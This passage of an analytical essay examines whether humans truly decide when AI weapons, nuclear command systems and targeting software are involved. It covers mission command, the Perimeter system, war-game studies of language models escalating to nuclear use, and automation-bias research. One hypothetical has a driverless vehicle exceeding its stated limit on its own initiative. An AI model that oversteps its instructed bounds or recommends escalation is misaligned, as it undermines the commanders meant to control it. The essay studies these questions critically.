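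Written limits also work only if people follow them. The 2023 directive requires weapons that use AI to meet the department's wider principles for responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog, in which officials said that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects surveyed included software for recognising targets. This is a problem for the view that autonomous weapons should be permitted because people will keep them within limits.

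### Meaningful human command

Directive 3000.09 regulates the weapon and the people who approve it. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose a way to think about the people who use it. They argue that "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, suggests someone who watches a machine and can step in at any moment. An enemy can jam the communications link that person needs, and constant supervision loses the speed that made the machine worth having. They think an officer should command a machine roughly as she commands a junior officer.

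The model is mission command, which grew out of the Prussian army and is now NATO's general philosophy. A commander tells her subordinates what to achieve and why, but leaves them to work out how. Her "intent" is a short statement of the operation's purpose, the general method and the result she wants. Subordinates have a duty to use "disciplined initiative", acting without further orders when circumstances change, as long as they stay within that intent.

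In 2020 the researcher Robert Bunker rated how well machines could meet the principles of mission command. Hepworth and colleagues revised his ratings.

| Principle | What it means | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | Commander and subordinate have confidence in each other | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Both grasp the problem they must solve | Yes and no | Yes, as functional confidence |
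| Commander's intent | The subordinate works towards the stated purpose and result | Yes and no | Yes |
| Mission orders | The orders give the result and leave the method open | Yes and no | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | The subordinate adapts the plan within the intent | Yes and no | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | The subordinate weighs risks and acts | Yes | Yes |

The new ratings rest partly on advances in AI and partly on a story in which a driverless vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes. She picks the middle one, tells it to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the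 detour. She approves when she hears about it later, and the soldier reaches surgery.

The story is invented, so the vehicle's success cannot show that a real machine would do as well. But the story does show how far the proposal goes, because the vehicle exceeds the limit it was given. It relaxes one instruction to serve the purpose behind the others, which most people would want an ambulance to do.

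They might not want initiative from a weapon. One of the five drones might find nothing in its square but detect tanks 300 metres beyond the edge, threatening the bridge the commander wanted to protect. A human lieutenant with initiative might go after them, but he might also guess that she drew the line there because of the village on the other side. The drone would have that information only if somebody had supplied it. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended area must break off or get further input from an operator. A drone that pursued the tanks on its own initiative would probably breach that rule, so the two versions of the permissive view differ more than they appear to.

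### Is "delegation" the right word?

Hepworth and colleagues write that a commander delegates authority to the machine. When she delegates to a lieutenant, she relies on the fact that he understands what she wants, can refuse a plainly unlawful order, and can be punished by a court if he commits a crime.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine does not understand as a person does, but think that it can have a working model of the mission, its goals and its constraints. For many purposes this may be enough. If a system reliably did what she meant across a wide range of odd situations, it would matter little to her plan whether it experienced understanding. However, she would need a great deal of testing to know that it was reliable, while she can learn a lot about a lieutenant by asking him to explain the order back to her. The driverless vehicle in the story also repeats its orders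 back, but a system can restate an order correctly and still fail to apply it to a case that nobody mentioned.

Refusal is a bigger gap. Müller counts it as an advantage that robots follow orders more closely than people, and adds that they do not intentionally commit war crimes "unless programmed to do so". That exception matters because an officer who wants a massacre needs the help of many soldiers, some of whom may refuse, while with drones she might need only a few technicians. At My Lai in 1968, some American soldiers refused to shoot Vietnamese villagers, and the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the troops and people they were about to kill.

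Designers could build in a kind of refusal, such as Arkin's governor, which would block an attack that broke its rules even if an officer had ordered it. This could prevent many mistakes and some crimes. But the governor would block only what its rules or training covered, and the army that owned the weapon could rewrite it faster than a commander could change a lieutenant's conscience.

An army cannot hold a drone accountable for the people it kills, but it can withdraw a faulty one and correct the software in every copy. A court martial cannot correct other officers in this way. Under the approach Hepworth and colleagues call "human command, AI-supported control", people keep all the accountability and the machine carries out part of the work. They suggest giving robots something like a rank, but only to mark what a robot is fit to do and its place in the flow of information.

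This seems the best answer available, but it gives up much of what "delegation" usually means. If a manager delegates hiring to a deputy, both of them can answer for a bad appointment. When the commander launches the drones, the only people who can answer for a bad strike are still the commander herself and those who built, tested and approved the drones. The White House memorandum defines a chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which excludes drones. It would be more accurate to say that she assigns the drones a task and uses her own authority in advance, through a conditional order to strike whatever matches a given description, in a given square, in the next 40 minutes.

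The word affects how much she thinks she has to know. An officer who has delegated to a trained lieutenant can reasonably leave some questions to him. If she has only issued a conditional order, she or her superiors must still answer all those questions, and she needs to know how the drones behave near farms before she sends them there. Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to train extensively with the machines for a similar reason. They also warn against treating machines as people. In their example, soldiers come to think that a supply vehicle has bonded with their sergeant, but it is following a familiar beacon because of a quirk in its training. Calling machines teammates with initiative seems likely to encourage this mistake.

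### What would show that machines obey the law better

Arkin and Müller both make a testable prediction. A fair test would put the weapon and human operators in the same situations, with the same rules, sensors and orders, and have independent lawyers judge the results without knowing which were the weapon's. The humans should include remote pilots with time to think as well as tired infantry. The situations would have to include ambulances, armoured tractors, men trying to surrender and an enemy who has studied the weapon, because a test with only tanks would not show whether the weapon can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The testers should also count the lawful targets that each side misses, since a weapon could avoid unlawful attacks by never firing.

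Testing would also require many trials. If human operators wrongly attack in one case in 100, a machine would have to handle 299 cases without error before testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate was lower. If the humans' rate were one in 1,000, it would take nearly 3,000 cases. Even then, the result would hold only for places and enemies like those in the test.

It is not clear that anyone has published such a comparison. Müller's paper gives reasons to expect fewer crimes but no measurements. Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated a prototype of the governor in simulation. This showed that software could withhold fire in scenarios they had prepared, but not that it would do better than soldiers in a real war. Individual disasters do not settle the question either. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia and the Rangers who fired on the wrong position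 in Afghanistan show only that both machines and people make mistakes.

Armies that follow Directive 3000.09 or a similar policy should have some of the data. American reviewers must see test results before a weapon enters service. But under the directive, they check the weapon against its own requirements and the law, and their list of checks doesn't include whether trained people would have made fewer unlawful attacks.

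## Whether the contrast with nuclear weapons holds

Harari's contrast between AI and the atomic bomb assumes that people make every decision about nuclear weapons. Even in 1945, though, the choice of city depended partly on the weather. On 9 August an American bomber crew had orders to drop the second bomb on Kokura, or on Nagasaki if they could not see Kokura. Haze or smoke hid the aiming point, and after three passes they flew on to Nagasaki. But officers had chosen both cities beforehand, and the crew applied the rule and could have turned back.

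The bomb had no part in that choice, but the system that carries an order to a bomb can affect how much is left for people to decide.

### Who can order a nuclear strike

In the United States, the president has sole authority to order a nuclear strike. An aide carries a briefcase of prepared attack options, and the president has a card with codes that prove who is giving the order. The codes don't show that the order is wise or that the president had time to think about it. If a submarine fired missiles from near the American coast, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide.

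Further down the chain of command, the two-person rule means that nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one alone. In a missile bunker, two officers must turn their keys together, and the missiles normally launch immediately only if a second crew in another bunker does the same. The rule protects against one deranged or disloyal officer, but it does not give the crews a say in whether to go to war. The air force trains them to carry out any valid order and does not tell them the targets. Each officer can refuse, like the conscript who pulls the cord on a gun, but other crews can launch the same missiles.

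Coded locks on the weapons themselves stop anyone without the code from arming them. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962 for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which sat on allied bases with only a few American guards.

The political scientist Peter Feaver describes an "always/never" dilemma in controlling nuclear weapons. A weapon should always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one aim tend to hurt the other. A code lock is meant to block unauthorised launches, but it also blocks an authorised one if an attack kills the people who hold the code. The US Navy long resisted such locks on its submarines' missiles for this reason. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force kept the launch codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that they would never delay a launch, but the Air Force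 denies this.

### Authority given in advance

President Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack could kill him or cut his communications before he could order the use of nuclear weapons. In 1957 he approved a policy that let certain senior commanders use these weapons if they came under attack and had no time to reach him. Detailed instructions were in place by the end of 1959. Under this arrangement, called predelegation, the president gives the authority in advance and someone else uses it later under stated conditions.

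Predelegation stayed secret for decades. Hill and Gerras (2024) recall that American leaders tried to calm public fears during the Cold War by promising that any nuclear launch would have a "human in the loop". Predelegation was consistent with that promise, but the human could be an unelected admiral.

Britain has a similar arrangement. Each new prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who open them only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government. The letters are conditional orders, like the one the commander of the five drones gives when she tells them to strike whatever matches a profile.

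The reasons for giving such orders are also similar. Eisenhower feared losing contact with his commanders, and armies in Ukraine automate the last part of a drone's flight because the enemy jams its radio link. In both cases the army must choose between a weapon that does nothing when the link fails and one that can act without further orders.

But Eisenhower and the British prime ministers gave the choice to people. A submarine captain who hears nothing from London can wonder whether his receiver has failed. He can also refuse to kill millions of people for a government that no longer exists. A drone can only compare its camera images with its target profile.

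### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closer to leaving the choice to a machine. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in 1985 and was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the whole leadership. The system's sensors detect the light, radioactivity, shaking and pressure of nuclear explosions. If Perimeter is triggered, rockets fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

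*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) counts the Soviet Perimeter system as an automated launch system. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, gave the fullest account of how it works, and he described something less automatic. The leadership had to switch it on during a crisis. The system then checked whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil and whether the links to the General Staff had gone dead. If both had happened, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. Yarynich said the designers had considered a version without those officers, but the leadership rejected it.

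If he was right, people remained in the system but had little left to do. The officers would have received orders only through the system and had no way to check what had happened outside, though they could still have refused to act. Outsiders cannot confirm how much discretion the officers had, or whether Russia has since changed the arrangement.

A fully automatic version of Perimeter would have decided in the functional sense, since it would have determined whether thousands of missiles were launched. With the drones, a commander decides whether to attack and the machines select which vehicles to hit. With Perimeter, planners had already chosen the targets, and sensors would have helped determine whether to strike them. Whether to attack is a much graver question than which targets to hit, and Soviet engineers could have handed it to relays and seismographs without any AI. Harari's contrast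 therefore holds for the bomb itself, but not for every system that people have attached to it or considered attaching.

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that automating a nuclear threat can make it more credible, because leaders who have given up some control cannot easily back down. That works only if the enemy knows about the automation, and the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret. Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death has less reason to launch in a hurry when a warning comes in. Automating part of the response could therefore give people more time to think.

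### Stanislav Petrov's judgement

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellites indicated an American missile launch, followed by four more. He suspected a false alarm, waited for other evidence and did not report the warning to his superiors as real. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

Petrov later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had detected nothing. His doubts were also statistically reasonable. Suppose the satellites produced one false alarm a year and a real attack was likely about once in 50 years. Then only one alarm in 51 would be real. Relations were very bad that autumn, but even if that made an attack ten times as likely, five alarms out of six would still have been false.

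An essay published by Project Syndicate argues that an immediate report from Petrov would "surely" have triggered retaliation. This goes too far, since Petrov could not launch anything and his superiors might have had doubts too. The essay also raises a serious worry when it asks whether he would have made the same call if AI had been involved. It points out that a learned model's workings are hard to inspect, and that leaders would have less time to decide even if AI were used only in sensors and targeting.

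Petrov's story is the standard example used to argue for keeping a person in control, and it partly supports that conclusion. He drew on information that the satellites did not provide, including his idea of what an American president would plausibly do. But engineers could have written part of his reasoning into software, such as a rule that no alarm counts until radar confirms it. Another officer might have followed the procedure. Having a person there helped because Petrov had grounds for doubt and was willing to act on them.

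### Which safeguards carry over

Nine states hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads. Warheads are expensive, and governments can and do protect each one with locks, guards and procedures. Ukraine alone builds millions of cheap drones a year, and front-line units launch them all day.

| Safeguard | Nuclear weapons | Drones like the commander's five |
|---|---|---|
| The head of state approves each use | Workable, because use would be so rare | Unworkable beyond a few special missions |
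| Two people must act together | Standard | Possible at launch, but slow for units that fly hundreds a day |
| Coded lock | Standard on many weapons | Cheap, and useful if the enemy captures the drones |
| Confirmation by a second kind of sensor | Satellites and ground radar | Possible, at some cost in weight and money |
| Control of scarce materials | Uranium and plutonium | Little help, since the parts are ordinary and anyone can copy the software |

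The first three safeguards concern who may launch a weapon. They work well for nuclear weapons because little is left to decide after the launch. A missile flies to coordinates that planners have chosen, and the people who launch it know, or could find out, where it will land. With autonomous weapons, much is still undecided after everyone with authority has approved the launch. Even if a second officer had to turn a second key before the drones took off, they might still dive at an ambulance. Of the safeguards in the table, only a second sensor helps prevent such mistakes. For instance, an infrared camera might show that a vehicle identified as armoured has the engine of a tractor.

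The always/never dilemma is easier for drones, though. If a country's nuclear missiles might fail to launch, an enemy could be tempted to strike first, so engineers cannot simply favour "never". When a drone does not strike, the army loses a cheap drone and perhaps a chance to hit one tank. Its designers can therefore adopt a strict rule that it does not strike if the target is in doubt. The enemy may learn to exploit this by making tanks harder to identify, and commanders would then press for a looser rule. That rule would miss fewer tanks but cause more wrongful deaths, and the country's survival would seldom depend on the choice.

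### Promises to keep people in control

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons (The News International, *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI*, 2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists seven of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made similar statements. The list omits Israel and North Korea.

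The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Congress then stated a narrower policy in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision. The act therefore protects the human role in carrying out the decision, but it is less clear whether it protects human judgement in the steps that inform it, which the 2022 review mentioned.

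The understanding that the United States and China reached in November 2026 is vaguer still. After President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than nuclear weapons, which his account does not mention, but a human can be involved without being in control. The commander of the five drones, for example, is involved when she launches them, and so was whoever switched on Perimeter. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

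No treaty binds states to these promises. Governments have found it easy to disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) puts it, but they have made no formal commitment to renounce it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also finds limited clarity about what states mean by "human-in-the-loop" or "human control". Two governments could therefore sign the same pledge but disagree about whether the human in control must be a president or could be a duty officer.

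AI can affect a nuclear decision without having control over launch. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for linking its forces relies on AI to make sense of incoming data, and one of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same network (*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026)). *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) identifies benefits in planning, maintenance and even human oversight, as long as people keep the critical judgements. AI systems outside the chain of command also pose risks. In September 2026 a group of American and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with only minutes to work out whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)).

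The digital-rights group EFF advises against giving computers the capability to launch nuclear weapons. This would rule out an automatic Perimeter, but it would not stop an official from asking a language model what to do.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models recommend in such situations by putting them in war games. In each simulation of an early experiment, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put copies of a single model in charge of eight invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024)). Most of the models they tested escalated, and some built up arms against each other. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are now several generations old.

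In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set up a more elaborate game with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

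At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule raised a lesser choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. It lost to both rivals when there was no deadline, but won three-quarters of its matches when there was. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne cannot fully separate its effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

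Jensen and colleagues' results look quite different. They gave eight models 151 crisis and policy scenarios written by international relations experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models recommended threatening to use them between 8 and 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

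The gap between 95 per cent and under 2 per cent arises partly because Payne counted games, which contained an average of about 31 choices by the two sides. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include one. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the studies were set up. Payne's models played a contest that one side had to win, and some were told that their leader tolerated risk or that the opportunity might not return. Jensen and colleagues asked for one recommendation at a time.

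Small changes to a prompt can also greatly affect a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a game in which launching guaranteed victory and the enemy could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese, with 30 runs in each language. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

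### What a move in a game shows about deciding

Within the game, the model decides in the functional sense, because several moves are open and its output determines which one happens. If somebody connected the same output to real missiles, it would determine whether they were launched. The experiments therefore support the claim that software could make such a decision if people let it, but an automatic version of Perimeter would have shown that too.

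The game results are much weaker evidence of what a model would do outside a game. The models had no information about any real victims, and their instructions often rewarded winning. People also behave differently in games, and neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues included human players for comparison. An earlier study that Jensen and colleagues cite did compare models with national-security experts, in a game without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

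The models' explanations read like reasons, but they do not establish that the models decide in the moral sense. GPT-5.2 described one set of nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". In one of Touchent's scenarios, when Claude Sonnet used moral words in English, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it did not. The model produces the explanation and the choice together, so this difference cannot show that the moral words caused the restraint.

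The models' answers are also unstable. Jensen and colleagues ran each escalation question five times and found that all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. People are inconsistent too, and a deadline or a change of wording can sway them, but a general who recommends a strike can be held to that recommendation and questioned about it the next day. An investigator asking why a model recommended a strike could run the same prompt again and get an equally fluent case for restraint. A president with ten minutes to read a single recommendation might never learn that the model could also have argued for restraint.

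## Whether approving a machine's recommendation is a human decision

An officer who approves targets proposed by software is in much the same position as that president, but may give such approvals dozens of times a day. Armies often point to these officers when critics say that machines decide whom to kill. Whether that is a good answer depends on what the officer adds to the recommendation.

Suppose the commander's five drones keep their radio link after all. When a drone finds a match, it sends back a picture with the vehicle boxed and labelled "armoured vehicle, 95 per cent", and it dives only if a captain presses a button. Pressing the button is a decision in the moral sense, however quickly he does it, because he could hold back, he may have reasons for going ahead (the system is usually right, the column is close to the bridge), and an inquiry can ask him for them. It is less clear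 that he decides in the functional sense. If he would press the button whatever the picture showed, the software has already settled which vehicle to hit and he only ratifies the choice.

### When an approver decides

One can test for this by asking what the captain would have done if the recommendation had been wrong. He decides, in the functional sense, to the extent that he would refuse a bad target and approve a good one. To do that, he needs:

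- time to look at the target and think about it;
- information that does not come from the system, or at least the raw picture, so that he can notice what the software missed;
- the ability to refuse without being punished for it, and without someone else approving the same target a minute later.

How often a captain refuses is some evidence that he uses this ability, but it is easy to misread. If he approves 98 targets out of 100, he may barely be checking them, or the software may have been right 98 times. He could also refuse five at random to look careful, which would be no better than refusing none.

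The captain's approval counts as a decision if he refuses wrong recommendations more often than right ones. An army could measure this in exercises by planting known mistakes in the queue, such as a picture of an ambulance labelled as a troop carrier. Airport security does something similar by showing images of fake weapons on X-ray screens. A captain who stops 18 of 20 planted mistakes and only 2 of 100 correct recommendations is plainly deciding, while one who stops about 2 per cent of each is not.

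Even a careful approver can choose only among the targets the software shows him, so he cannot pick a tank it has missed. If it lists ten vehicles, he is more likely to ask which of them to hit than whether to hit any. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists such framing effects among the concerns about decision-support systems, along with automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking) and a bias towards taking action.

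### A court's test for credit scores

The EU's highest court faced a similar question about loans. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks a score for how likely a customer is to repay. EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. When a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, the agency argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

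In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

The ruling does not apply to armies, since EU data protection law does not cover national security. But it is a useful comparison, because the court considered what usually happened after a low score as well as the fact that a bank made the final choice. For a targeting system, the equivalent question is what share of the people or objects it marked were then attacked. The court also treated the agency, not its computer, as making the automated decision. By analogy, those who built a target list and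 set its threshold would share the decision with the officer who signs.

However, the test measures how much a score influences a decision, not whether anyone checked the score. A doctor who almost always follows a reliable laboratory result draws strongly on it, but may still have thought about each patient. An officer who examined every target and agreed with nearly all of them would look the same under this test as one who examined none, though planting mistakes among the recommendations would reveal the difference.

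### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how easily a machine can change people's minds. Participants saw eight grey aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its assessment, and the participant could change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times and never learned which answers were correct.

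The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot told them that it was fallible and that the final choice was theirs, but not that its opinions were random.

| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the target correctly at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
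| Reversed the choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Were correct after the robot had disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online experiment, people whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. This can happen when people are usually right at first, because most of the answers they might change are correct. Making the robot more humanlike made little difference, since people changed their identifications 65 per cent of the time even with a plain machine that answered in a text box. They were somewhat more reluctant to change their answer when they had first seen civilians. In the laboratory, people who kept their answers had rated their confidence at about 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who changed them.

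Holbrook and colleagues point out that the task does not resemble real targeting. The participants were not soldiers, and they could check the robot only against a fading memory. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves, so it wasn't foolish to defer to it. The experiment is good evidence that the right to refuse is worth little to people who have no independent information, but it is much weaker evidence about an officer watching live video.

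### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave people a task in which they could check the advice they received. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and the United States. Respondents had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and only seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer.

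Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI system, the chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. But these figures combine good and bad advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI system, not how often it misled them.

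*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later study of future officers. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 earlier respondents of similar age who had also been to university. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI system 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds where it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

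Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, which is sensible. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The public had averaged 52 per cent in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, while the cadets averaged 77 per cent. The adjustment may not fully remove the effect of such a large gap in skill.

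The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that people underuse such advice much more often than they wrongly follow it. This finding is doubtful because the study defines following advice as switching to it. It counts 516 rounds in which cadets rejected correct advice, which is almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they should have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent ≈ 519). The study therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting correct advice when they identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the AI system agreed and kept their answer.

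People sometimes reject good information from machines, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did before shooting down the Iranian airliner. But better machines may make people more likely to accept bad information. A captain whose system has been right 300 times in a row has little reason to expect that the next target will be an ambulance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people accepted more errors from automation that was always highly accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied.

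In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. This is only partly reassuring, because people who defer too much may not notice it. People may also doubt a machine's judgment about how many deaths are acceptable but trust it to tell whether a shape in a picture is a tank.

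### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can fire by itself or wait for its crew's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

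Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained mainly to recognise threats rather than false alarms.

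A minute might be enough to question a classification if there is other evidence to check it against. The crew did check whether the aircraft would identify itself electronically, but they got no answer, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They also had a strong reason not to refuse, since waiting could have killed them if the object had been a missile. The captain with the five drones has much less to lose by waiting, because at worst a tank gets away.

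### Lavender

The best-known allegations of rubber-stamping concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the extract in Longreads (2024), one source said officers normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. An officer quoted in Magzter's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* described checking dozens of targets a day and having "zero added-value as a human".

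If this is accurate, those officers decided very little in the functional sense. Abraham also reported that the army knew that about one in ten marks was wrong. Checking that the target is male would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a man who merely shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

Israel's armed forces, the IDF, deny most of this. They told *The Guardian* that they use no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. They described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

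*The Washington Post* later interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the army's systems, in an investigation that the NZ Herald republished. Three of them contradicted the army's reply, saying that Lavender scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score. Checking a recommendation from Lavender or from the Gospel, a related system that proposes buildings and other targets, took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. Some soldiers attacked people with no confirmation, and at times the only check was that the target was male.

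Kahn and colleagues cite the *Post*'s investigation to support their view that the early reports of approvals in seconds were "likely incorrect". That view seems too generous to the army. The investigation casts doubt on 20 seconds as the usual time, but it supports the more serious allegation that the army sometimes dropped the checks. The two accounts could also describe different stages of the process, with an analyst spending several minutes on a name and another officer then taking 20 seconds to sign. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

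Officers who checked only that a target was male were not necessarily showing automation bias, because their superiors may have told them that this was enough. Kahn and colleagues similarly hold that when soldiers follow procedures that place too much trust in software, senior commanders are at fault. On this account, commanders decided how much checking to require and how many civilian deaths to accept, while the software largely determined which men the army would attack. The commander and her five drones divide the work in a similar way, although in Gaza a person approved each strike.

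The number of civilians who died because of AI is harder to establish. Some of the *Post*'s sources think automation increased the death toll by producing targets so quickly. The army says its tools have reduced harm to civilians and made its targeting more accurate. According to the Israeli group Breaking the Silence, the army accepted about 15 civilian deaths for each low-level militant. A limit that high would have led to many deaths even if human analysts had picked every target, and no published data separate its effect from that of automation.

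### A thousand decisions an hour

The American military's main system of this kind is the Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images with other sensor data, uses image recognition to identify possible targets, and passes requests to strike them up the chain of command. Articles about Maven often mention a figure of 1,000 an hour but differ on what it measures.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, reports that army leaders hope units will be able to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including "choosing and dismissing targets". The figure is older than the study. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* mentions a "1,000 Decisions an hour exercise" in June 2023, which tested whether the corps' data were ready.

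Later articles turned the original hope about decisions, including decisions not to strike, into a claim about how many targets the software can propose. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* refers to targets in the headline but still refers to decisions in the text. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* states that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets per hour for strikes.

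The original aim is demanding enough. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one person making 1,000 decisions would have 3.6 seconds for each. More people could take longer:

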